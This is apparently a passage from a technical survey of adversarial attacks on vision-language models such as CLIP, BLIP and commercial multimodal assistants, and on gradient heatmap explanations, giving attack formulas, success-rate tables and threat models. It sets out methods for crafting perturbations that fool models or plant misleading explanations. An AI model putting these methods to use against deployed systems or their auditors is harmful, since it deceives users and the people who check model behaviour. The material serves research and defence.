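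In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) drop the third stage of set-level guidance because they found that choosing the word again usually weakened the attack. They also add dictionary synonyms to the candidate words, and cut the picture into blocks that they shuffle and rotate before computing each gradient.

The attack from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tries to subtract the surrogate's quirks. They average all the pictures in the dataset into a blur with almost no content, add a little noise, and compute a perturbation on that. Since there is hardly anything in the blur to attack, they reason that this perturbation mostly reflects the surrogate. They add it to the real picture, compute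 the gradient r there, and remove most of the part of the ordinary gradient g that points the same way:

$$d = g - 0.9\,\frac{\max(g^{\top}r,\,0)}{\|r\|_2^2}\;r.$$

Each sign step then uses the corrected direction d. The correction can also weaken the attack. From TCL to ALBEF, Yu and colleagues' attack succeeded 93.4% of the time, while SA-AET, an older attack without the correction, reached 98.7%. That makes sense if two models with the same architecture share some of their quirks, since the correction would then remove something useful to the attacker.

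The contrastive attack by Li and colleagues also pulls the picture towards captions of other photos. It updates the picture 50 times, each time using ten random crops that are also rotated, flipped or changed in brightness.

| Attack computed on ALBEF, 8/255 | Image steps | TCL | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only (PGD) | 10 | 24.0% | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| Set-level guidance | 10 | 87.9% | 36.7% | 39.6% |
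| Gao and colleagues | 10 | 91.6% | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 8 | 97.7% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 97.3% | 74.9% | 77.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, combined with SA-AET | 10 | 98.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| SA-AET with more steps and transformations | 50 | 99.6% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 50 | 98.5% | 81.1% | 85.4% |

The best attacks now fool CLIP about 80% of the time without access to it, if the attacker may change one word and shift each colour value by up to eight levels (8/255). With a colour limit of 2/255, the best comparable figure is 52.2%, from Liu and colleagues.

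The number of steps understates the difference in computation. Set-level guidance processes five sizes at each of ten steps, or about 50 versions of each picture, while Li and colleagues' attack processes about 500. In their own comparison, giving SA-AET 50 steps and a stronger set of image transformations raised its success on CLIP ViT-B/16 from 55.6% to 75.7%, so the contrastive objective and their other changes account for only about five more points.

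The text budgets don't match exactly either. All these attacks replace one word, but set-level guidance picks from ten candidates, Liu and colleagues accept any synonym above a similarity threshold, and Chen and colleagues use their dictionary. Some of the improvement may come from a wider choice of words rather than a better image perturbation.

Transfer also depends on the surrogate. Attacks computed on CLIP with ResNet-101, a convolutional model, do much worse against ALBEF than the attacks in the table, reaching 28.8% for Chen and colleagues and 49.4% for Li and colleagues.

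### A text or a picture as the target

The retrieval attacks above are untargeted. An attacker who wants a specific error, such as the model mistaking a tank for an ambulance, can raise the picture's similarity to the text "an ambulance" or to a photo of an ambulance. The text is easier to get, but attacks that use it as the target can be less effective.

One reason is that a text vector says little about where a matching picture's vector should be. At CLIP's typical similarity of 0.3 for a matching pair, the picture vector $\hat u$ and the text vector t are related by

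$$\hat u = 0.3\,t + 0.95\,w,$$

where w has length 1 and is perpendicular to t. The text fixes the first part and leaves w open, and w makes up most of the vector. An attacker who only raises the similarity to t can end up in a place where no photo of an ambulance would be. Freiberger and colleagues' altered picture, which matched the titles of ten artworks better than the artworks did, shows how far the score can get from what a picture looks like. A score that high in one model's space may not mean anything to another model.

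A photo of an ambulance supplies the whole vector, including w. If the altered picture's vector reaches a cosine of 0.995 with the photo's, the distance between them is 0.1, and by the inequality given earlier, any text's similarity to the two pictures differs by at most 0.1. The altered picture therefore also matches "emergency vehicle" and "white van with a siren" almost as well as the photo does, without the attacker having to target those texts. This guarantee holds only on the surrogate, but two encoders that both recognise ambulances are more likely to agree about a photo than about an arbitrary point that happens to score well against two words.

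The second reason is that many models that write text don't use CLIP's text encoder. They pass the image encoder's output through a small projection network and into a language model. To fool such a model, the attacker needs an image-encoder output that the language model will describe as an ambulance. Encoding a photo of an ambulance produces such an output, while the text vector is only a stand-in for it.

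A picture also has a drawback as a target, because its vector records the background, the lighting and other details the attacker doesn't care about, and some of the budget goes into copying them. Li and colleagues similarly object that much of what image vectors contain is unrelated to the caption. The photo should still be the better target when the attacker needs a full description to change, but this argument doesn't show that it is better in every case.

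AttackVLM, a 2023 method by Zhao and colleagues, uses surrogate models such as CLIP and BLIP to create attacks that transfer to models that generate text. Zini and colleagues cite it as the black-box counterpart of their own attack, which has white-box access and uses an image as its target.

### One perturbation for every picture

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is one list of pixel changes that the attacker can add to any picture. To first order, the best one for a collection of pictures X is

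$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{x\in X} g(x)\Big),$$

which is FGSM with the gradients added up before taking the sign. It works only as far as the gradients of different pictures have something in common, because otherwise they cancel.

There is some evidence that a good part of what fools a model doesn't depend on the photo. Yu and colleagues computed perturbations on their blurred average picture, or on pure noise, and added them to real photos. The perturbations still worked on the CLIP model used to compute them and transferred fairly well to the other version of CLIP, but lost much more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL. They weren't universal, since each was still computed against the photo's own caption. Yu and colleagues plot success relative to the surrogate's, so the absolute rates are unclear.

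In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) first tried two existing methods for universal perturbations, with the distance between each picture and its captions as the objective. Success rates were poor, especially on models other than the surrogate. The researchers attributed this to the narrow focus on pictures and trained a generator network instead.

The generator turns a fixed piece of random noise into a perturbation, with caption vectors as extra input. Its main training loss is CLIP's contrastive loss turned upside down. If S is the sum of $e^{s/\tau}$ over matching pairs of altered pictures and captions, and D is the same sum over deliberately mismatched pairs, then CLIP's training makes the share S/(S + D) large, while the generator's training minimises

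$$\log\frac{S}{S+D}.$$

For the mismatched pairs, Fang and colleagues draw a batch of captions at random and keep those furthest from the clean picture. A second term pushes the altered picture's vector away from the clean picture's vector. They also train a matching generator for text, which produces a single word to replace an important word in any caption.

Training such a generator takes far more computation than attacking one picture. Once it is trained, the attacker needs no gradient, no surrogate and almost no time per picture, which would matter to someone who wanted to alter a million pictures.

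### Models that write text

Captioning isolates the effect of perturbing the picture better than retrieval does, because there is no input caption to alter. In the usual experiment, researchers compute the perturbation on ALBEF for retrieval, then use BLIP, another model, to caption the perturbed picture. They score the caption with CIDEr, which measures how closely its wording matches captions written by people. BLIP scores 133.3 on clean MSCOCO pictures.

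At a budget of 2/255, set-level guidance lowers BLIP's score to 116.0 and Liu and colleagues' attack lowers it to 104.6. At 8/255, the scores are 91.4 with set-level guidance, 56.3 with Yu and colleagues' attack and 50.3 with Li and colleagues' attack. The image perturbation therefore transfers by itself, but BLIP keeps most of its accuracy at the smaller budget.

With white-box access to the image encoders, Zini and colleagues tested four newer models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. Their attacks took 50 steps and used perturbation budgets of 0.05 to 0.20, or about 13 to 51 levels out of 255, well above the usual 8. For the targeted attack, they paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photos with another photo chosen at random, then tried to make the model describe the second photo when given an altered version of the first.

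| Model | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Untargeted, ε = 0.20 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93.7% | 97.5% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision | 99.8% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Spoiling a model's description of a picture is much easier than making the model give a chosen one. Both columns need some caution, because the judge was another language model and Zini and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size. Some untargeted successes may be pictures that the model would have described differently after any visible disturbance, or pairs of descriptions that merely emphasise different things.

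The low figures for Phi-3.5-Vision may be no better than chance. About 12% of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so both photos show a dog in roughly 1.4% of random pairs, and the judge might well accept a description of one dog as a match for the other.

The best possible attack within each budget may do more damage than these figures show. A budget of 0.20 permits every perturbation that a budget of 0.05 permits, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the budget grows. Success stays flat for Phi-3.5-Vision and nearly flat for FastVLM, probably because of limits in the search, such as the number or size of the steps.

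The attack needs little memory because the attacker never runs the language model while computing the perturbation. On an 80 GB graphics card, it used about 10 to 13 GB, whereas attacking through the whole model took 35 to 38 GB. The difference grows with the size of the language model. In the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the image encoder holds only 0.9% of the parameters.

Zini and colleagues note that this large version uses the same image encoder as the small one they attacked. An attacker might be able to prepare a picture on the small model and use it against the large one, or against any product built on the same encoder. Zini and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer between models and leave that to future work.

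Li and colleagues tested transfer to commercial models, using perturbations computed on ALBEF at 8/255. They showed each model a picture and asked whether it matched a caption, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

| Model | Wrong on unaltered pairs | Set-level guidance | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.9% | 50.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 41.0% | 79.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | 21.8% | 63.3% | 79.0% |
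| Gemini 2.0 | 7.0% | 30.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.0% | 36.0% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.5% | 17.6% | 40.3% |

These high rates don't measure the effect of the picture's perturbation alone, because the caption in the question also had a word replaced. If the new word makes the caption false, "no" is the right answer, but the test counts it as a success for the attack. Liu and colleagues criticise the usual way of choosing replacements because it goes by context and can swap a word for its opposite, so such cases can't be rare. Asking about the altered picture with the original caption would separate the two effects.

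## How can a small perturbation change a classifier's heatmap but not its label?

An explanation attack changes a model's heatmap while keeping its prediction the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) introduced such attacks on image classifiers, using sign steps like those of iterative FGSM. The attacks are possible because many heatmaps are gradients, and two nearly identical pictures can have almost the same score but very different gradients.

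### Heatmaps that use gradients

Let S(x) be the score that the network gives its predicted class before the softmax. The simple gradient heatmap gives each colour value j the importance

$$I(x)_j = \frac{|\partial S/\partial x_j|}{\sum_i |\partial S/\partial x_i|}.$$

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, justify measuring importance by gradient size with the same linear approximation that underlies FGSM: a value matters if a small change to it changes the score a lot. The heatmap uses only the sizes of the gradient's entries, whereas FGSM uses only their signs. Dividing by the total makes the importances add up to 1, so to change the heatmap, an attacker has to change the relative importance of different parts of the picture.

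Simple gradient heatmaps are noisy, as Noack and colleagues note, and they often don't match people's intuitions about what matters. They also fail when a score has levelled off, because a feature can then be essential to the score and still have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient over M pictures on the straight line from a reference picture $x^0$ to x:

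$$I(x) = \left|\,(x - x^0)\odot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \nabla S\!\left(x^0 + \tfrac{k}{M}(x - x^0)\right)\right|.$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Ghorbani and colleagues used M = 100 with an average image as the reference, and again divided by the total. Before absolute values are taken, the heatmap's entries add up to roughly S(x) − S(x⁰), so they split the difference in score among the pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for the reference image.

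### Three ways to move a heatmap

Ghorbani and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

with the further condition that x and x + δ have the same predicted label. D measures how much the heatmap has changed. They try to solve this with the update of iterative FGSM, putting D in place of the loss, and choose D to suit one of three goals.

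| Attack | What D measures at the altered picture x′ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | $-\sum_{j\in B} I(x')_j$, where B holds the k most important values of the original | Lowers the importance of what mattered most |
| Mass-centre | $\lVert C(x') - C(x)\rVert_2$, where C is the average position in the image, weighted by importance | Moves the whole heatmap to another part of the image |
| Targeted | $\sum_{j\in A} I(x')_j$, where A is a region the attacker picks | Concentrates importance in that region |

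The steps can change the label. After the last step, the program therefore considers every picture it has produced, keeps only those with the original label, and returns the one with the largest D.

Like attacks that increase the distance from a clean vector, the mass-centre attack needs a small initial disturbance because D is zero at the original picture.

### Why the attack needs second derivatives

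The heatmap is already a gradient, so finding out how it responds to the pixels means differentiating a second time. Write g for the gradient of S and H for the matrix of its second derivatives. Let s be the signs of g, $s_B$ the same list with zeros outside B, and ρ the share of importance that B currently holds. For the top-k attack on a simple gradient heatmap, the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla D = -\,\frac{H\,(s_B - \rho\, s)}{\|g\|_1}.$$

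The targeted attack's gradient is the same, except that A replaces B and the sign is reversed. As with an encoder's Jacobian, backpropagation computes the product without building H. Integrated gradients require this product for each of the 100 pictures on the line, so each step takes about a hundred times as much computation.

In a ReLU network, however, H is zero within each linear region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of explanation methods, describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the heatmap as piecewise constant. The training loss can still curve inside a region because of the softmax, but the heatmap uses the score before the softmax. The attacker's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the sign step leaves the image unchanged, even though the heatmap may be different in a linear region close by.

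A network with two pixels and the score

$$S(x) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

shows the problem. This score is just the larger of the two values. At (0.51, 0.50) the score is 0.51 and the first pixel has all the importance. At (0.50, 0.51) the score is still 0.51, but the second pixel has all the importance. Each value has changed by only 0.01, or about 2.6 levels out of 255. But an attacker at the first picture gets no hint of this from the second derivatives, which are zero.

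Ghorbani and colleagues solve this by replacing every ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, while they compute the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The second derivative of softplus is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,(1 - \sigma(\beta z))$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Its maximum is β/4, at the ReLU's kink, and it falls toward zero on both sides. In the two-pixel network with β = 100, the heatmap at (0.51, 0.50) becomes 73% for the first pixel and 27% for the second. The first pixel's importance rises with $x_1$ and falls with $x_2$, both at a rate of about 20 per unit. To lower it, the sign step decreases $x_1$ and increases $x_2$. A step of 0.01 gives (0.50, 0.51), which is the second picture. The attacker then uses this picture against the original ReLU network, where all of the importance moves from the first pixel to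 the second.

A large β approximates the ReLU more closely but confines the curvature to a narrow strip around the kink. An attacker still gets almost no signal outside that strip.

### One sign step against influence functions

Some explanations point to training examples instead of pixels. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test picture $z_t$ would change if a training picture $z_i$ had counted for more in training:

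$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i).$$

Here L is the loss with its correct label and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Only the first factor depends on the test picture. Ghorbani and colleagues treat the influence as linear in that picture and derive the best single step just as Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM. To reduce the influence of the three most influential training pictures, they use

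$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{x_t}\sum_{i=1}^{3} I(z_{(i)}, z_t)\Big).$$

(By their definition of influence, the version in their footnote has the opposite sign.) This attack is the closest of theirs to FGSM, since it takes one full step and replaces only the loss.

ReLU units don't block this attack because it differentiates once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the picture. That mixed derivative is not zero even in a linear model, where the derivative of $w^{\top}x$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, which changes with the picture.

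The researchers tested the step on an Inception v3 whose last layer they had retrained on 1,000 photos to tell roses from sunflowers, which it did with 97.5% accuracy on validation photos. They then attacked 200 test photos with changes limited to 8 levels. On average, only two of the five most influential training photos stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. After random changes of about 10 levels, the rank correlation was still 0.8. In one case the attack made the network more confident that a sunflower was a sunflower, but the training photos that supposedly explained this changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

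The stability of influence rankings in deep networks is also hard to guarantee. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) studies shifts in the data distribution rather than altered test images, and a standard analysis in the paper could not certify any pairwise ranking as stable. The rankings may still be stable, since the bounds may be too loose to show it.

### How far the heatmaps moved

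Ghorbani and colleagues tested the heatmap attacks on 512 ImageNet pictures that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, labelled correctly. Each attack took 300 steps of half a level. As a baseline, they moved every value by ε, choosing up or down at random.

At a budget of 8 levels, the random changes alone reduced the overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after to less than 30% for all three kinds of heatmap. Two unrelated heatmaps of 224 by 224 pixels would share about 2% by chance, so 30% is far from a complete change, but it is a large effect for noise that rarely alters a label. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap much further, by similar amounts, although the mass-centre attack changed the heatmaps most visibly. In an example of the targeted attack, the classifier still recognised a trailer truck, but the heatmap highlighted a cloud above it.

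Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack. Averaging probably helps, because the attacker has to change many gradients at once, and perturbing the picture moves the points near the reference only slightly. But averaging doesn't help in the two-pixel network with a black reference picture. Every point on the line changes sides together, so integrated gradients swap the pixels' importance as completely as the simple gradient does.

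The random baseline's success also gives reason to doubt the measurement. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that overlap counts a one-pixel shift as a complete miss. They instead counted a top pixel as matched if the other heatmap had a top pixel within three pixels in each direction. For random sign changes and simple gradients on ResNet-50, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.79. With a one-pixel margin, the top-k attack on integrated gradients for MNIST also looked weak, because the score rose from about 40% to above 90%.

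However, the more lenient score has a much higher chance level. A margin of three pixels gives each top pixel a window of 49 pixels. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over a 224-by-224 heatmap, their windows would cover about 63% of it, so even two unrelated heatmaps would score about 0.63. Real top pixels cluster, which lowers this figure, but a score of 0.79 is still weaker evidence of similarity than it appears.

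Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare heatmaps before and after a perturbation, and classed 70% of the responses as agreeing with the lenient score. This category included people who preferred the altered heatmap to the original, so the survey is weak evidence that the two looked alike. Ghorbani and colleagues' own results support the main point better. They found that random changes disturbed small patches but left the heatmap's overall shape mostly intact, whereas the mass-centre attack moved the heatmap. The overlap score exaggerates the effect of noise, but that exaggeration doesn't explain why a heatmap would move from a truck to a cloud.

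More recent networks are also vulnerable. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) took a picture from the class that the model ranked second, found the values most important to that picture's label, and blended them faintly into the original picture. This method doesn't use the network's gradients in a sign step. With a blending weight of 0.03, no value can change by more than 3% of its range, which is just under 8 levels. The table gives the total change in the simple gradient heatmap, as a percentage of the original heatmap's total, when they blended in the top tenth of the values.

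| Network | Blended picture | Random noise | Change in confidence, blended picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.9% | 40.1% | 1.09 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.8% | 23.6% | 0.75 points |

The blending did only slightly better than noise on ResNet-18. It did about twice as much on the vision transformer, although the transformer's predictions were steadier.

### Why the label can stay the same

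To first order, a perturbation δ changes the score by $g^{\top}\delta$ and the score's gradient g by Hδ, where H is the Hessian. Keeping the score fixed therefore rules out only one of 150,528 directions, and the attacker can search the rest for a δ that makes Hδ large.

If a model is purely linear, with $S = w^{\top}x$, the gradient is $w$ for every picture, so $H$ is zero and no perturbation can change the heatmap. FGSM can still change the label if the model has many inputs.

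Ghorbani and colleagues next consider a single non-linear unit, $S = q(w^{\top}x)$. Every entry of its gradient changes by the same proportion,

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{g_i} = \frac{q''(w^{\top}x)}{q'(w^{\top}x)}\; w^{\top}\delta.$$

The best perturbation within the budget is ε sign(w), which makes $w^{\top}\delta$ equal to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. This sums many small contributions, which is also what makes FGSM effective on large images. The paper presents this as the simplest case of a fragile heatmap. But if every entry of the gradient changes by the same proportion, dividing by the total cancels the change, so the paper's normalised heatmap does not change. The example explains how the gradient's overall size can change, but not how importance can move from one region to another.

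For that, a network needs at least two units that look for different things. With one hidden layer, $S = \sum_j v_j\, q(w_j^{\top}x)$, the derivatives are

$$g = \sum_j v_j\, q'(w_j^{\top}x)\, w_j, \qquad H = \sum_j v_j\, q''(w_j^{\top}x)\, w_j w_j^{\top}.$$

Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the weight vectors $w_j$ are orthogonal. The score then changes fastest along a combination of all the $w_j$, while the gradient changes fastest along the one with the largest $|v_j q''|\,\|w_j\|^2$. If 100 units contribute equally to the score, the cosine between these two directions is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, an angle of about 84 degrees. Perturbing the input in the direction that changes the heatmap most therefore has only a tenth of the greatest possible effect on the score.

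The researchers also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using a network with softplus units, and concluded that the directions can be perpendicular. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions would be nearly perpendicular anyway. The result therefore mainly shows that the label and the heatmap are vulnerable to largely unrelated changes.

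The CIFAR-10 heatmaps were harder to change than the ImageNet heatmaps, which fits the argument about the number of inputs. The networks also differed, so image size may not be the only reason.

### Imposing a chosen heatmap

Ghorbani and colleagues' targeted attack only pushes importance into a region. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, reproduced an entire heatmap of their choice. In one example, the heatmap of a photo spells out that someone has manipulated the explanation. They minimise

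$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x') - h^{t}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2,$$

where h is the heatmap, $h^t$ the target and f the network's list of outputs. The second term keeps the probabilities of all the classes nearly constant, which is a stricter demand than keeping the label. They use ordinary gradient descent instead of sign steps and set no limit ε. The changes stay small because the search starts from the original picture and adjusts it gradually.

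They also replace ReLU with softplus during the search, and get slightly better results by gradually raising β from 10 to 100. The search starts with a smooth network, which gives useful directions even far from any kink, and ends with one that closely resembles the real network.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the attack on six explanation methods, using VGG-16 and 100 random ImageNet pictures for each method. The methods included integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance backwards through the network by its own rules rather than using a plain gradient. The target was always the heatmap of another random picture. After 500 to 1,500 steps, the heatmaps closely resembled their targets, every picture kept its label, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The attack also worked on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

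They explain the results with the geometry of pictures that have the same score. These pictures form a surface, and the gradient at each picture is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the score. For a softplus network, they prove that two nearby pictures p and $p_0$ on the surface satisfy

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0).$$

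Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the weights.

In the two-pixel network, the pictures with a score of 0.51 form two straight edges that meet at a right angle at (0.51, 0.51). The two pictures with swapped importance lie on different edges, 0.014 apart in a straight line but 0.02 along the edges. The curvature at the corner is infinite, so nothing limits how fast the heatmap can change. Softplus rounds the corner and limits its curvature to β/√2. With β = 1, going from one picture to the other turns the unit gradient by only about 0.01. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) describes this kind of corner as a ridge with very different heatmaps on its two sides.

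The theorem only sets an upper limit on how much a heatmap can change, so it guarantees that low curvature keeps a heatmap stable, but not that high curvature lets an attacker impose any heatmap. It also covers only the simple gradient, while the experiments succeeded with other methods too. Dombrowski and colleagues recomputed the altered pictures' heatmaps with a small β and largely recovered the original heatmaps. This is stronger evidence that curvature is a cause, and it also suggests smoothing as a defence.

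### Is a moved heatmap a false one?

Ghorbani and colleagues warn against concluding that the explanation methods are broken. A simple gradient heatmap shows how sensitive the network is to tiny changes in one particular picture. The attack changes the picture, and the new heatmap correctly shows the network's sensitivity for the changed picture. On this view, the attack exposes a weakness in the network, which responds to different pixels in two pictures that look the same to us.

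Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) use this in *Rethinking Robustness* to criticize how researchers test explanation methods. They argue that two pictures count as similar only if the network also gives them similar scores, and that otherwise the test measures the network's weakness instead of the method's. They found that an older measure of stability ranked explanation methods differently on well-trained and badly trained networks, while their own measure gave the same ranking on both.

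This objection applies less to Dombrowski and colleagues, who held all of the network's outputs nearly constant. Kiourti and colleagues allowed the predicted class's pre-softmax score to change by up to 5, which alone can change that class's odds by a factor of about 150.

A heatmap can correctly show where the score is most sensitive to small changes and still mislead, because people usually read it as showing which parts of the image the network used to recognise the object. In the truck example, the altered heatmap means that small changes to the cloud would now affect the truck score most. This doesn't mean that the network recognised the truck by the cloud, and covering up the cloud might not change the label. A doctor who used a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy would be assuming that it showed which part of the image led to the label.

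Even without an attacker, part of a gradient heatmap may describe how the network would respond to pictures it will never be given. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that two functions can agree on every natural picture but have completely different gradients in directions in which natural pictures never vary. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, which lean along directions in which the data barely vary, would have the same effect on a heatmap.

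Some sudden changes are even desirable. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider explanations that tell people how to get a different decision. One example is a website that rejects profile photos without enough contrast between the person and the background. The right advice is to make the person lighter if they are already slightly lighter than the background, and darker if they are slightly darker. An explanation that changes only gradually between these two photos must pass through a point where its advice is useless. They prove that, for some continuous models, no explanation method can both always give useful advice and change gradually.

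However, this theorem doesn't justify the heatmap highlighting the cloud. In the photo example, the sign of the advice flips, but Ghorbani and colleagues' heatmaps discard signs by taking absolute values.

Stability alone seems to be a poor test of an explanation. In Kiourti and colleagues' comparison, integrated gradients were among the less stable methods but agreed better with the effect of removing pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmap over noisy copies of the picture, was the second most stable method but agreed worst. Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that such a trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. The two-pixel network is a simple example. With β = 1, the smoothed heatmap is very hard to change, but it divides the importance almost equally between the pixels when the actual score depends on only one.

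Tan and Tian also prove that a heatmap's stability depends on the network's stability, and conclude that a robust network gets robust explanations without extra work. In practice, this may depend on the kind of robustness, since *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that heatmaps of adversarially trained networks could still change noticeably while the prediction stayed the same.

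## What changes in the threat model when the target is the explanation?

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what they must leave unchanged. For FGSM against a classifier, the attacker wants a wrong label, knows the weights and can change each colour value by up to ε. An attacker who targets the explanation has to know more and leave more unchanged, and usually needs a person to look at the result.

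| | Label attack | Explanation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label, ranking or description | A misleading heatmap next to an unchanged answer |
| Victim | A program that acts on the label, or a person who trusts it unchecked | A person, or sometimes a program, that uses the heatmap |
| What must stay fixed | The picture's appearance | The picture's appearance and the model's answer |
| What the attacker must know | The model, or one similar enough for transfer | The model and the method that computes the heatmap |
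| Measure of success | Share of pictures with a wrong label | Change in the heatmap among pictures that keep their label |
| Monitoring that could notice | Accuracy checks, or comparing the labels of a picture and a smoothed copy | Comparing heatmaps from different methods, or those of a picture and a smoothed copy |

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) points out that the usual definition of an adversarial example involves people only as viewers of the input. Someone who also sees the label can often overrule the label. Nobody has time to read a heatmap while a car drives itself or a filter screens millions of posts, so an attacker would care only about the label in those cases. Explanations matter to a developer debugging a model, an auditor looking for bias, or a customer who wants to know why a bank refused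 them a loan. If the bank's model rightly rejects an application but the explanation is wrong, the applicant doesn't learn what to fix.

The reader's expertise also matters, because a novice may accept any explanation, while an expert will notice one that is plainly wrong. Vadillo and colleagues argue that an attacker needs an ambiguous case to mislead an expert, such as a picture with two objects in which highlighting the second looks reasonable. They reason from cases and ran no experiments.

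Success is also harder to define. A label is right or wrong, and later events may reveal the error, as when a patient doesn't recover. There is rarely an agreed correct heatmap, so researchers compare the new heatmap with the original and choose how different it must be to count as changed.

### Why the attacker has to know the explainer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, assumed an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the explainer, the program that computes the heatmap. Their attack, ADV², aims to produce a label and a heatmap that the attacker chose in advance. They tested it against four kinds of explainer and had to adapt it for three of them. For simple gradients, they smoothed the ReLU units, as Ghorbani and colleagues did. Another explainer searches for the parts of the picture that most affect the prediction, so the attack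 has to alternate between updating the picture and updating an estimate of the heatmap.

A perturbation computed against one kind of explainer often failed against another. An attacker who knows the classifier perfectly can therefore still fail by guessing the wrong explainer. An attack on the label doesn't carry this risk because it doesn't depend on the explainer.

### Four combinations of label and heatmap

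ADV² minimises a loss with one term for the label and one for the heatmap:

$$\min_{x'}\ -\log p_t(x') + \lambda\,\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the label t, h is the heatmap, $h^t$ is the heatmap the attacker wants, and λ is the weight on the heatmap term. The basic version uses repeated sign steps, like PGD. The attacker can set t to the original label or a different one, and $h^t$ to the original heatmap or a different one, which gives four combinations.

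| Label | Heatmap | What the reader sees | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Nothing unusual | None; a defender wants this outcome |
| Kept | Changed | The right answer with a misleading heatmap | To discredit a good model or misdirect the reader |
| Changed | Kept | A wrong answer with the expected heatmap | To get past someone who uses heatmaps as an alarm |
| Changed | Changed | A wrong answer with a new heatmap | To make the wrong answer look justified |

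**An attack can change the explanation while keeping the label.** Ghorbani and colleagues' heatmap attacks do this, as does Dombrowski and colleagues' method of imposing a chosen heatmap. The explanation can also be a sentence. In *Black-Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations*, Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro attacked NLX-GPT, a model that uses CLIP's image encoder to name the activity in a photo and then writes a sentence justifying its answer. They had access only to the model's outputs, so they searched through recolourings and photo filters instead of computing gradients. For up to 77.5% of 1,829 photos, they found an edit that kept the predicted activity but changed the explanation.

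That figure depends on a generous threshold. The researchers counted an explanation as changed if its similarity to the original fell below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eleven people helped set this threshold, and they rated sentence pairs just below it as "somehow similar". The edits also had no budget ε, so some are easy to see.

Baia and colleagues' search also changed the predicted activity label while keeping the explanation heatmap similar for up to 64.6% of the photos. Random edits did this for about 22%.

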